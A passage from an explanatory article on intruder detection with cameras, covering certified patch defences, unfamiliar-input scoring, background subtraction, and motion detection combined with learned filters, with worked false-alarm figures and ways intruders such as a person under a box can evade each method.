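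A cardboard box defeats the method because the masks can remove a patch from the image but cannot reveal a person hidden behind the box. Each of the 120 masked images would show part of the box or none of it. For a crawling person, the defence helps only if the detector recognises part of a crawling body. If the detector misses the person in the clean image, there is usually nothing to certify, and masking half the body seldom makes detection easier.

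Weather also affects the certified rate, which is the percentage of test images that passed the checks. The proof applies to each image that passed. If fog makes the detector miss more people when half the image is blank, fewer images will pass.

### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

A different strategy is to raise an alarm whenever the input is unlike the training data, without identifying it. The simplest version uses the model's confidence scores. If every known kind of object scores below a set limit, the system treats the input as unfamiliar and sends it to a guard.

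This works only if unfamiliar inputs get low scores, and often they don't. In the earlier example, raw scores were around 2 for targets and around −1 for background, with a standard deviation of 1. An object scoring 5 would get odds of more than 700,000 to 1 of being a target, but only about one real target in 740 scores that high. The model therefore assigns its highest confidence to an input that resembles almost nothing in its training data.

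Real models make the same kind of error, including the classifier that Alcorn's team tested on objects in strange poses and, reportedly, the Air Force's target-recognition program.

Another approach measures the distance from known examples. Shortly before a network gives its answer, it has reduced the object to a list of numbers, called features. Engineers record the average μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the training examples of a class. For a new object with features z, a simple distance is

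d² = Σ ((zᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²

If the raw score is the only feature, the object at 5 is three standard deviations from the average target and six from the average background. The system uses the distance to the nearest class, so a limit of 2.5 standard deviations would flag the object despite its high confidence.

A distance check can miss an unfamiliar object because the network learned its features to separate the training classes and may have discarded whatever makes the object strange. The check would probably also miss someone under a cardboard box, because a picture of a box is familiar. An attacker with a copy of the system can also search for a pattern that keeps both the alarm score and the distance low.

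The distance limit also involves the usual trade-off with false alarms. If an operator sets it to flag 1% of ordinary frames, a camera that checks one frame a second will flag 864 a day. On the first day of snow, it might flag nearly every frame. Those flags would correctly warn that the detector is working in untested conditions, but they wouldn't help a guard find an intruder. Lohani and colleagues make a similar point in their survey of perimeter alarms, which treats intrusions as only one of many kinds of anomaly.

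### When the detector finds nothing

Both kinds of score have a more basic problem in a detector, because they normally apply only to objects it has found. If the detector draws no box around a somersaulting Marine, there is no confidence to compare with a limit and no list of features to measure. The check can catch a person the detector mistook for a dog, but not one it treated as background.

Scoring the whole frame needs no box but is a weak test for small objects. A person 35 pixels tall and 12 wide covers about 0.02% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame. A passing cloud can change the frame's features far more than the person does.

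DetectorGuard, an earlier defence by two members of the ObjectSeeker team, pairs the detector with a classifier hardened against patches and raises an alert when the classifier finds an object that the detector missed. When Xiang and colleagues tested it with YOLOR and patches placed on the objects, it guaranteed an alert or a correct detection for 12% of VOC objects and 3% of COCO objects. It also raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images.

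At one frame a second, those rates would produce roughly 2,100 to 4,500 false alerts a day, though probably fewer at an empty fence. The classifier also learned from labelled examples of known objects, so both models could miss a person in a posture that neither had learned.

### Alarms for anything that moves

Motion detection finds a region worth checking without identifying what is in it. The simplest method subtracts each frame from the next and marks the pixels that changed. It is fast, but it can leave holes in a moving object. The middle of a plain brown box looks the same in both frames, so only its edges show up.

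Background subtraction compares each frame with a stored picture of the empty scene. In one common form, the system keeps an average brightness for every pixel and updates it with each frame:

new average = (1 − a) × old average + a × current brightness

Suppose a patch of grass has an average brightness of 100 and the system reacts to differences above 12.5. A cardboard box with a brightness of 140 differs by 40 and triggers it immediately, even if no one ever labelled a picture of a box. If the box stops and a is 0.01, the difference shrinks by 1% per frame. After 116 frames it drops below 12.5, and the system treats the box as background. With a at 0.001, this takes 1,163 frames. The slower setting keeps a motionless intruder detectable for longer, but it also prolongs false alarms from a new shadow or a parked van.

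Lohani and colleagues list changing light, shadows, moving backgrounds and video noise among the main problems of background subtraction. Camouflage is another, because an intruder whose brightness matches the grass differs little from the background. Infrared lamps on some cameras attract insects and spiders, and raindrops close to the lens appear as thick stripes. Shadows don't affect a thermal camera, but it costs at least six times as much as an ordinary one.

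The number of false alarms outdoors can vary greatly between products. IPVM's *Video Analytics for Perimeter Violation Examined* (2008), an article by a South African installer, describes a one-week test of three products, each running on two cameras, at a site with harsh shadows from smokestacks and from pedestrians behind a slatted fence.

| Product | Alarms in a week | Alarms per camera per day |
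|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 429 |
| B | 16,000 | 1,143 |
| C | 175 | 12.5 |

Even the best of them exceeded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design goal of at most two a day per zone. The installer chose the one that raised the fewest alarms. He reported at most one false alarm per camera per month at the easiest sites and an average of at most one per night at the hardest. He attributed much of this low rate to careful setup, which took three or four hours per camera, and to cleaning the lenses monthly.

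He also put the detection rate at "essentially 100%", based on customers' daily tests. He had a commercial interest in the product, and the article doesn't say how the test intruders moved. Its figures are also 18 years old. After Sandia monitored one device outdoors between September 2010 and April 2011, Norman (2012) reported in *Assessment of video analytics for exterior intrusion detection applications* that modern video analytics had significantly reduced the high nuisance alarm rates of earlier systems.

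### Motion first, then a learned filter

Many systems combine the two methods. Motion detection picks out anything that moves, and a learned model then decides whether it is a person or a vehicle. This saves computing, because the model runs only when something has changed, and it removes most alarms from shadows and animals. But an alarm needs both stages to respond, so the overall detection rate is the product of their rates, as it is for a sensor and a guard.

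The table uses product B's 1,143 alarms per camera per day, all assumed to be false, and invented detection rates. The motion stage is assumed to detect 99% of people, however they move. One filter accepts only objects it classifies as people, while the other rejects only objects it classifies as harmless, such as rabbits and shadows, and sends everything else to a guard.

| | Motion alone | Filter accepts only people | Filter rejects only harmless things |
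|---|---|---|---|
| Walking person detected | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Crawling person detected | 99% | 40% | 94% |
| Person under a box detected | 99% | 2% | 89% |
| False alarms per camera per day | 1,143 | 23 | 114 |

The filter that accepts only people removes 98% of the false alarms and almost none of the alarms caused by people walking. But it brings back the learned detector's original weakness, because it discards the alarm when the motion stage detects the moving box. Walking past the camera does not test for this fault. If the system's records still contain rejected events, an operator can look for it by having a guard review a random sample of them each week.

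Rejecting only what is clearly harmless keeps most of these detections but lets through five times as many false alarms. That could be acceptable on a quieter system. If the motion stage produced 12.5 alarms a day, as product C did, the same filter would leave about one a day. A confidence or distance score is also more useful here than in a detector working alone, because the motion stage supplies a region to score even when the detector draws no box. If the moving object resembles none of the harmless examples, the guard still sees it.

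An intruder can still try to resemble something on the harmless list. The Marine behind the fir tree would be difficult to catch, because swaying branches are among the first things an operator wants to ignore. Tracking helps, because a branch swings back to where it started, while a tree carried by a Marine keeps advancing. A rule that flags anything large that has moved several metres would catch both the tree and the box, but it would also flag deer and large sheets of windblown plastic. A guard could check these alarms at a fence where nothing that size should be moving, but there would be far too many at a busy loading dock.
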